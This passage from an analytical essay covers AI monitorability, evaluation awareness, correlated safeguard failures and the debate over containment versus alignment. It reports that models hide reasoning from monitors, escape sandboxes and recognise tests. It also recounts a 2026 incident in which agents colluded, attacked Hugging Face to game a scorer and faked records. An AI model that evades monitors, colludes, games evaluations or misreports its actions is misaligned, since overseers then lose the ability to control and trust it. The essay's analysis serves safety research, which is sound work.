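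The first of these trends is hard to avoid because it comes from ordinary progress. Developers want models that predict text better, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence that such models can do more work without writing it down. This can happen even if developers avoid training a model to hide its reasoning.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. In AISI's pre-release tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. 凤凰网科技 gives a limit of about six minutes for the models AISI had tested before. Recent models were also better at leaving specified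 content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without instructions.

In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

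These results shouldn't be compared directly with the 83% catch rate for overeager actions, because the monitors and tasks differ. But an overeager agent is trying to finish its user's work and doesn't try to avoid notice, so a monitor's catch rate on such agents is a poor guide to how often it would catch one that is trying to evade it. Monitoring works best on agents with good aims and occasional bad judgement. A company that expects its monitor to stop a misaligned agent has to test the monitor against an agent that is trying to get past it.

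An agent's visible reasoning can also be misleading. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in which Mythos 5 had acted against real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A monitor that took the written reasoning at face value would have concluded that the agent believed it was harming nobody.

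Developers may be able to repair some of the damage with further training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its reasoning helps predict its answer. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. The training doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it avoids directly rewarding the model for fooling one. But reasoning that predicts an answer can still omit the motive for it, and this problem is hardest to solve when a capable model is hiding its motive.

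Companies still have good reason to monitor AI systems. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI calls oversight more critical because alignment remains unsolved. It considers monitoring useful where bad behaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

### Models that recognise tests

Monitoring also supplies much of the evidence that a model is aligned. Evaluators put the model in situations where it could misbehave, watch what it does and count the failures. This works only if the model behaves in the tests as it would in real use.

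In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. These observations make good behaviour harder to interpret, though neither proves that the models behaved better because of their suspicions.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one run out of 100 when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing, evaluators would see about ten failures in 1,000 test runs. If it suspects a test in 96% of the runs, only the other 40 can reveal a failure, and there is a 67% chance that evaluators will see none. They might then report no failures in 1,000 runs, although only 40 of those runs showed how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

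A model that considers whether it is being tested may still decide that the situation is real, or behave well for reasons unrelated to being watched. It may also suspect tests just as often during real work, in which case its good behaviour would carry over. For this reason, cheema distinguishes being aware of a test from behaving differently because of it. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may suspect a test but should act as if the consequences may be real. Evaluators can check whether it does by comparing its behaviour in situations that are identical except for how much they resemble a test.

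Bad behaviour is informative even when the model suspects that it is in a test or simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated.

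## When several safeguards fail for the same reason

Companies combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, a strategy engineers call defence in depth. How much protection this gives depends on how often the safeguards fail together. For example, if an agent wrongly believes that its targets are simulated and the monitor accepts this, the agent's training and the monitor both fail because of the same false belief.

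### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a company has ten safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time, and harm gets through only if all ten fail. If they fail independently, this happens one time in ten billion (0.1 multiplied by itself ten times). If they always fail together, it happens 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses these two cases to show the appeal of defence in depth and its weak point.

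Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. Engineers often describe them with the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. It divides a safeguard's failures into a share β, whose cause disables the other safeguard too, and a share 1 − β that affects it alone. For two safeguards that each fail with probability p:

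P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance of a shared cause, and the second is the chance that both happen to fail separately.

| β | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0140 | 0.00059 |
| 0.2 | 0.0264 | 0.0021 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Shared causes matter more as safeguards get better. With β at 0.2, two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time are 2.6 times as likely to fail together as independent ones would be. If each fails only 1% of the time, they are about 21 times as likely.

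Adding more safeguards doesn't solve this problem. With β still at 0.2, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together 2% of the time, only slightly less often than two would. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for safeguards on generative AI, includes a proof that extra layers cannot guarantee a joint failure rate below the probability of the shared cause.

The beta-factor model overestimates how often every member of a large group fails together, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables them all. A handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, still recommends the model where data are scarce, but notes that plant operators have typically moved to one in which a cause can disable two pumps and leave a third pump working. If half of the shared causes leave the third safeguard working, the three safeguards in the example fail together 1.2% of the time instead of 2.1%.

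To find shared causes, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several parts to that cause. If a flood stops two pumps in the same basement, the flood is the root cause and the shared location is the coupling factor. Sharing software, staff or procedures can also be a coupling factor. One standard checklist for industrial safety equipment gives β values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices they trigger, such as valves.

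Safeguards can share a coupling factor even when engineers have deliberately varied their designs. Some nuclear plants have backup water pumps with two kinds of drive, electric motors and steam turbines. According to the NRC, both kinds failed at the Sequoyah plant in 1998 because of their packing, a part they had in common. Safeguards can also share an assumption. In 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the flow was substantially larger than the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. Any safeguards sized from that analysis would have been too small, however different their designs.

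### Seven alignment techniques and their weaknesses

Dung and Mai ask whether alignment techniques have this problem. They consider seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

- Cost: developers can't or won't pay for safety, for instance by accepting a less capable model.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
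- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to defeat a technique in which one checks another.
- Narrow training: teaching a model something specific, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.
- Judging: evaluating a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: a model applies its alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

They then judge which of these conditions threaten each of seven techniques. "Yes" means that the technique is vulnerable.

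| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Narrow training | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate the model's answers | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback: a model rates the answers against written principles | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
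| Debate: two AIs argue before a human judge | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering: researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI: a system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification: people split hard tasks among weaker AIs and train a new model on the results | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

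Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit the way companies already build models. But AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share all five of human feedback's weaknesses, so adding them to human feedback covers none of those weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both.

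The table lists fewer failure modes for two techniques than Dung and Mai describe in their discussion. There they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and that very high capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI. This affects one of their conclusions, because they call these two techniques promising for having the fewest failure modes. When the weaknesses in the discussion are counted, iterated amplification has four, twice as many as representation engineering.

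Dung and Mai recommend public funding for Scientist AI and iterated amplification because private companies are unlikely to accept the loss of performance. They consider Scientist AI the more practical of the two. They want more research on fitting debate into standard training, with representation engineering as an additional layer. They also give high priority to studying how alignment training generalises, since six of the seven techniques depend on it, and to political action that would make developers more willing to make sacrifices for safety.

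These recommendations rest on a principle that applies to any safeguard. Adding a less reliable safeguard with different weaknesses often prevents more harm than adding a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of those already in place. Suppose a company's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If the company adds a second that fails 5% of the time, always in cases where the first also fails, harm gets through 5% of the time. If it instead adds one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, harm gets through 3% of the time.

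The study does not provide enough information to estimate β. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, and two techniques with identical rows might still fail on different occasions. The entries are also the researchers' own judgements, which they call highly exploratory. The study compares alignment techniques only with one another, so it leaves out monitoring, containment and other measures that limit the harm an imperfectly aligned model can do. Dung and Mai consider such measures promising because they work so differently from alignment techniques.

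### How often models make the same mistake

Companies often use one language model to check another, so it matters whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

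More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their developers and designs differed. Using one model's answers to mark another's therefore counted their shared mistakes as correct. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the marker, especially those from the same developer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions about real events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This figure probably overstates how far the models share biases, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models share the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Even so, a company gains little from a second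 opinion that is uncertain about the same things as the first.

AI-written programs also fail together. Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews later experiments with AI-written programs. In one, which covered 224 problems and twelve models, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Buying models from several companies may therefore add less variety than it seems to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also raises this concern.

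*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a coding agent's situation. It tested five safeguards on 1,119 proposed agent actions, of which a safeguard should have blocked 560. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of safeguards | Harmful actions each misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
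|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge behaved almost exactly as independent safeguards would, but nearly five times as many actions got past both of the two judges as would have if the judges were independent. In the beta-factor formula, that corresponds to a β of about 46%, far above the 1% to 10% for industrial sensors.

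Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

The rules and the judge together are equivalent to 2.1 independent layers, and the two judges to 1.3. A second judge is still worth having, but it adds about a third as much as an independent safeguard of the same accuracy would.

How well a safeguard works alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to other safeguards. When Yang added the fixed rules to groups of three judges, the groups caught 17 to 28 more harmful actions. Adding a fourth judge instead caught 0 to 13 more. An extended set of rules missed 20% fewer harmful actions on its own, but added no more to the groups than the original rules did. These counts treat a referral to a human as a miss, and counting it as a catch considerably reduces the rules' advantage over a fourth judge.

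Two judges can miss the same actions without sharing a flaw, because some actions are hard to recognise. Suppose each judge misses 2% of easy cases and 82% of hard ones, and one case in ten is hard. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both judges miss the same 6.8% of cases, instead of the 1% expected if every case were equally hard. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the judges' shared misses, depending on the method. To the extent that difficulty is the cause, switching to another company's model won't help much. A safeguard that doesn't have to recognise harm in the same way, such as a login that cannot delete records, might help more.

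The good result for fixed rules also has limits. Developers had already tuned or patched the rules on two of the study's three sets of actions. On the third, unfamiliar set, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions, and when they were paired with judges, the failures of the two were about midway between independent and completely overlapping.

### Causes that could reach all four measures

A jump in capability could weaken alignment, containment and monitoring together. Training that worked on an earlier model may not carry over to a stronger one. The stronger model may also find a hole in the sandbox that its predecessor missed, and it may do more of its reasoning without writing it down for a monitor to read. A company that switches models takes on all three risks at once. Reliability is a partial exception, since a more capable agent usually makes fewer mistakes. The company can reduce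 the risk by giving the new model narrow permissions until engineers have tested the sandbox and the monitor against it.

Several safeguards can also be missing from the start because no one was willing to pay for them. A firm in a hurry may choose whichever agent completes the most work, give it broad access and skip the approval step. This affects some of the four measures more than others. A deployer can set up a read-only login in minutes, whereas better alignment requires the developer to spend money on training.

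When the same model serves as agent and monitor, anything in its training that misleads the agent may also mislead the monitor. Claude Code hides the agent's reasoning from the monitor, which removes one reason they might fail together, but the two still share their training. A monitor from another developer would reduce the overlap only somewhat. Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers just 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two models from different companies. Every pair of judges in Yang's main comparison, including pairs from different vendors, shared significantly more misses than chance would predict.

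When one organisation runs several safeguards, a single mistake can affect them all. In the misconfigured cybersecurity tests described earlier, people wrongly believed there was no internet access. As a result, the containment was missing, Claude was misinformed and people had little reason to watch closely. Industrial engineers take this kind of cause seriously. Rausand and Lundteigen describe an older checklist for estimating β that gives operating procedures more weight than any other factor, including the separation of equipment, though the weights are expert judgements.

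Separate systems help even within one organisation. Sakharov explains that ATLAS, one of the Large Hadron Collider's detectors, has a safety system that can shut down equipment independently of the system that normally runs it. A company can do something similar by having its database team, rather than the team that deploys the agent, set the agent's permissions and keep its logs.

The agent itself can be the shared cause. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) draws on work by Littlewood and Strigini, who applied the study of redundant components to security, where the common cause is an adversary. An agent with a harmful goal could look for an action that its login permits, the rules don't match and the monitor misclassifies. Even if those three safeguards almost never fail together by accident, they fail together every time the agent finds such an action. Nobody was trying to defeat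 the safeguards in Yang's experiment, and Yang warns deployers not to rely on two apparently independent layers to stop an adversary.

### Which measures fail most independently

Containment and alignment probably share the fewest causes of failure. A wrong aim comes from a model's training, which doesn't change what a database login permits, and an error in the permissions doesn't make the agent's aim worse. Containment also pairs well with reliability, because an agent's mistakes don't change its permissions. Yang's results support this indirectly, because the fixed rules, like a login, work without any model's judgement. A login should do better than the rules, since an agent can reword a command to avoid a pattern, but rewording doesn't give it a permission it lacks.

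Alignment and reliability are closely linked because both are properties of the same trained model. A change in training can affect both. For example, training on human preferences can make a model repeat its mistakes more confidently. When that training goes wrong, neither property can serve as a backup for the other.

Whether monitoring is likely to fail along with alignment depends on its design. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning relies on the agent to write honestly, so deception defeats both alignment and monitoring. Models that recognise tests create a similar link, because the evidence of their alignment comes from watching them, and they may behave differently when tested. A monitor that counts deleted rows and stops the agent at a fixed number doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or another model's judgement. It still needs correct settings and a working connection to the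 database, which it may share with the containment.

Yang's figures suggest that a company with one model judge gains more from adding fixed rules than from adding a second judge. A second judge cut missed actions from 10.5% to 5.2%, while fixed rules cut them to 1.3%. But fixed limits can do little when the task itself is to change or delete live records. The company then depends mostly on alignment, reliability and a monitor that can judge intent, which are the safeguards most likely to fail together.

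## Whether containment can make up for missing alignment

Fixed limits rarely fail for the same reasons as a model's training, and a company can set up some of them in minutes. It could therefore put most of its effort into containment and monitoring, and accept an agent whose aims nobody can verify. Researchers disagree about whether this would be safe, mostly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

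### The case for defences outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for relying mainly on defences outside the AI system. They say people can prevent a loss of control either by stopping a capable AI from gaining dangerous power or by making sure that a powerful AI doesn't act against human interests. Researchers who expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) doubt that anyone could keep power from it, so they concentrate on alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan think that keeping power from AI is more promising.

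Kapoor and Narayanan start with misuse. Someone who asks a model for a persuasive email may be planning a phishing attack, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, but marketers ask for the same thing. The request is harmful because of the rest of the attacker's plan, which the model has no access to. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless to marketers, and accepting them would help attackers. The model could judge better if it had the user's private data, but that would violate the principle of least privilege and give thieves a new target. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want the main defences to be downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff who can recognise phishing.

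They expect the same defences to protect against misaligned AI, but the phishing example supports this claim less well. A model that writes a phishing email lacks information about the user's aim, while a misaligned model acts on its own aim and may be able to predict exactly what harm it will do. Missing context therefore explains why alignment can't prevent misuse, but not why it couldn't stop a model from attacking somebody unprompted.

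Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that an AI that took its orders too literally would fail early, because organisations try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because it had been told to fetch some quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They consider it an engineering problem that a model might behave well only until it had gained power. Defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. Many kinds of control also lie between trusting the model's judgement and having a person approve everything. For instance, engineers can add circuit breakers that stop a system at a set threshold, or design it so that people can reverse what it does.

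All of this depends on Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that AI won't become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They grant that keeping a "galaxy brain" in a box would be terrifying, but they don't expect to face that problem. As tests of their prediction, they named two tasks at which they think AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people: forecasting geopolitical events and persuading others to act against their own interests.

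### Hackers and intelligence services

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects that prediction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group sees no reason for progress to stop at the level of the best humans. In forecasting, for example, teams overtook individual experts and then improved further with better tools. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, leading to a profound jump in capability.

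It still describes control as valuable while AI is close to human level, because control gives people time to find something better. In its own scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. For a coding agent in 2026, then, both sides recommend containment but disagree about whether it will keep working.

To explain why it might not, the AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad and not-Mossad. A good password will stop an ordinary criminal, but if Israel's intelligence service wants your data, nothing you do will help. Ordinary cybersecurity works because defenders can usually make three assumptions:

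- They know which parts of their system are friendly. A spam filter isn't plotting against its user.
- No attacker will spend as much on them as a government could.
- Attackers can't escape or overturn the legal order that protects the defender.

Intelligence services can't make any of these three assumptions, so they also worry about the loyalty of their own people. However good its computer security is, the CIA still has to ask whether an employee is a Russian spy. A hostile superintelligence would break all three. The AI Futures Project concludes that it is better not to have such an enemy in the first place, which means solving alignment.

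The first assumption is doubtful, since a company that uses one model to monitor another can't be certain the monitor is aligned. But the comparison with espionage supports containment as well as alignment. Intelligence services vet their staff and also restrict what each person can read, because vetting sometimes misses a spy. Developers' tests can likewise miss a misaligned model if it recognises that it is being tested.

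Mickens doesn't choose between containment and alignment either. Interviewed about the incidents of summer 2026 for the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, he called for stronger sandboxes, which his research group works on, and said that even leading companies can't guarantee a model's alignment in every situation.

The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users determine how quickly AI is adopted, though hospitals may be more cautious. This is a better answer to the claim that organisations try AI on minor tasks first. In 2025, an untested update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. X briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

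The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk could be zero and that research might settle the question. The AI Futures Project objects that people who are unsure whether something is dangerous shouldn't act as if they knew it was safe. In early March 2020, some observers dismissed the risk of a COVID pandemic in much the same way. The objection is sound, but it supports preparing in general and doesn't establish that alignment research is the best way to prepare.

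### Motives and options

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two things that developers can change. "Motivation control" shapes what an AI wants, and "option control" shapes what it can achieve by misbehaving. According to Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one. A simplified version is:

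value of going rogue = P × S + (1 − P) × F

P is the AI's chance of success if it goes rogue, S is how much it values success, F is how much it values the outcome if it fails, and C is how much it values cooperating. It goes rogue if PS + (1 − P)F is greater than C. Suppose F is 0 and S and C are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the developer changes | P | S | C | Value of going rogue | What the AI does |
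|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 100 | 60 | 70 | Goes rogue |
| Restricts its options | 20% | 100 | 60 | 20 | Cooperates |
| Rewards cooperation | 70% | 100 | 75 | 70 | Cooperates |
| Changes its motives | 70% | 50 | 60 | 35 | Cooperates |

Now suppose the AI becomes more skilled, and its chance of success rises to 80% in every row. The AI with restricted options goes rogue because 80 is more than 60, and so does the one with the reward, because 80 is more than 75. The AI with changed motives would cooperate even if it were certain to succeed. But nobody can measure S directly, so a developer may believe training has lowered it when it hasn't. Restricting options doesn't require knowing the AI's motives, but somebody has to keep P low as the AI improves.

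Carlsmith thinks the main obstacle is "superhuman strategies", meaning plans that people couldn't have thought of beforehand, or couldn't recognise as harmful while the AI was carrying them out. Monitoring has an advantage over other limits here, because a monitor only has to recognise a plan in progress, whereas an engineer has to close every route in advance. But monitoring can be too slow, or too expensive to apply to everything. If a company reviews a random 10% of an agent's actions and a harmful plan takes five actions, there is a 59% chance that nobody reviews any of them.

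Carlsmith expects that containing a superintelligence would take superhuman help from other AI systems, both to design the limits and to watch for attempts to get around them. He calls it "extremely dicey" to rely on systems that might be misaligned too, since they could approve a harmful action or deliberately leave a hole in the limits. Containing a superintelligence therefore probably requires another capable AI that people have good reason to trust. Containment can't replace alignment at that level, because someone must first have aligned the helper.

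Rewards have a similar weakness, because a powerful enough AI can take whatever its developers offer without earning it. Rewards are more promising for weaker systems, but developers still have to work out which rewards would motivate the AI and convince it that they will deliver them.

Carlsmith recommends doing as much as possible both to shape an AI's motives and to restrict its options, but relying heavily on restrictions only temporarily. Early systems that people can control would help with research on how to shape motives, and that research would have to mature before anyone built a superintelligence.

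### Finding misalignment and correcting it

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a strategy for developers who may not know how to align a model reliably but might be able to tell when they have failed. A developer trains a model as well as current methods allow, then audits it in several ways, such as examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release and retrains it if there is a serious warning sign.

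*Putting up Bumpers* calls for some of the same safeguards as AI control, a form of containment that prepares for the worst, but it uses them and the warnings they raise mainly as evidence of how well aligned the model is. The approach tries to reach alignment by trial and error, so it only works if alignment is achievable.

Retraining until a model passes also creates a risk of its own, because the model that finally passes may just be good at passing. Suppose that a share m of training attempts produce a misaligned model, that a misaligned model passes every audit with probability q, and that aligned models always pass. Then

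share of passing models that are misaligned = mq ÷ (mq + 1 − m)

If audits miss 5% of misaligned models and half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 99% of attempts produce a misaligned model, the figure is 83%. The same audits can therefore be reassuring or nearly worthless, depending on how hard alignment is, and people disagree about that. The calculation also assumes that the miss rate stays fixed, but developers who adjust their training after each failure may gradually train models to get past the audits.

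Anthropic acknowledges this problem. It thinks a developer with a good set of varied audits might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three audits, even a handful of repetitions could lead to failure. It also restricts the strategy to systems at about the level of human experts. An AI that reasons about safety much better than people might find ways past the audits that no human tester would try.

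### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark it was using to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from one another. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

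Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. They looked for another way to get a passing score and soon worked out how to produce the right answers. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

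The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing took part. An excerpt from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong describes one agent that stayed out because it judged the activity malicious.

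The investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, even though some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable.

The incident happened during an evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the models ran without the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI's products have. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cyber filters OpenAI had switched off for the test. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often OpenAI's products would do such a thing, but it shows that a released model was also willing to do it.

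Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that security specialists mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, and there is good evidence for this. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about one, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The monitoring worked, but staff failed to act on the alert. The strategy in *Putting up Bumpers* would fail in the same way, because it relies on developers stopping when warned.

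Many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment instead. A better sandbox would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have been willing to attack an outside company for a test score. Agents had also faked some entries about their own actions in about 7% of the records that the investigators examined, though only in small trials. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

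Either better alignment or a sound sandbox would have protected Hugging Face. If the agents had reported that their tasks were impossible, the weak sandbox would have done no harm, and a sound sandbox would have kept them from reaching Hugging Face however they were aligned. But a sound sandbox wouldn't have stopped them from cheating and faking records inside it, which could have left OpenAI with a false measure of how well its models can hack. And better alignment in these agents wouldn't have protected anyone from a next model whose training went less well.

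Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, set out to judge the dispute in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He harshly criticizes OpenAI's security. One OpenAI team saw an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing. When the agents' traffic crashed a server in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the server without fixing a flaw that had been publicly known for weeks.

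Other facts in Green's account suggest that carelessness at one company is not the whole explanation. Anthropic found similar incidents of its own, and Google's Gemini had attacked some websites. Several of the flaws that OpenAI's agents used were unknown until then, so quicker repairs couldn't have closed them. The escapes also continued. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached an outside chatbot without permission. By then the company had introduced stricter sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

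The September case can still support either side. The agent got through a hole in the new limits, but this time OpenAI noticed and stopped the training, as it should have done in June.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed

In their September 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan regard the incidents as primarily a security problem, and they think known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't think security methods from 30 years ago are enough. They consider controlling agents an unsolved problem, and they think control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in it.

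They also argue that further investment in control is likely to do more good than further investment in alignment, mainly because companies weren't using the control techniques that already existed. They would rather identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks by agents, and build a defence against each than treat a rogue agent as the source of an endless list of dangers. They want funding for research on better controls, tools that put existing research into practice, and changes within companies so that staff use those tools. They would also make AI companies legally liable for what their agents do.

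They admit to three mistakes in their 2025 essay. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing models. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking. But they think events support their view that dangers will emerge gradually. The agents' behaviour came to light, and caused a public outcry, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

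These corrections weaken the original argument more than the new essay acknowledges. The 2025 essay relied on organisations to try AI cautiously and on markets to punish carelessness. Neither protects outsiders from an agent that escapes during a test, before there is a product to sell. The mistake about hacking matters even more, because containment fails if an agent is better at breaking into computers than its operators are at securing them, even if it is no better than people at forecasting, persuasion or anything else.

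The claim about further investment could still be right. Suppose a sandbox fails half the time because nobody has applied the known fixes, and applying them would cut this to 5%. That would prevent 90% of the escapes at little cost, and alignment research could hardly prevent as many for the same money. But this gain is available only once. Reducing failures from 5% to 0.5% would take new research, and better training might then be the cheaper way to prevent the same harm. The neglect of containment is therefore a reason to spend on it next, but it doesn't show that containment could make up for missing alignment.

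An earlier LessWrong essay, *I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, takes the opposite view. One concern is that results from today's control experiments may not carry over to future systems. For example, models that continued to learn while in use might find it easier to collude with one another. The essay is more tentative about which field has better untried ideas. Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence of neglect is stronger on that question, at least for the next few years.

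### When a company can set alignment aside

Whether containment can make up for missing alignment depends on the harm, the task and the agent. The arguments on both sides suggest that if four conditions all hold for a particular harm, a company can prevent it without knowing what the agent is trying to do.

To contain a harm, the company must be able to specify it in advance. It can do this for deleted customer records, but not for subtle security flaws in the agent's code, because nobody can list all the flaws. Some harms also consist of steps that are each innocent on their own. After incidents with a long-running internal model, OpenAI paused its use and began monitoring whole sequences of actions to assess what outcome they were working towards. This requires judging intent, which a company can't do with a fixed rule.

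Containment is less able to make up for missing alignment when an AI does safety research. An AI asked to test whether a new training method makes models more honest could sabotage the work by choosing a slightly unfair comparison or leaving out the one experiment that would reveal a problem. Honest researchers do both by accident, so no rule could separate sabotage from mediocre work.

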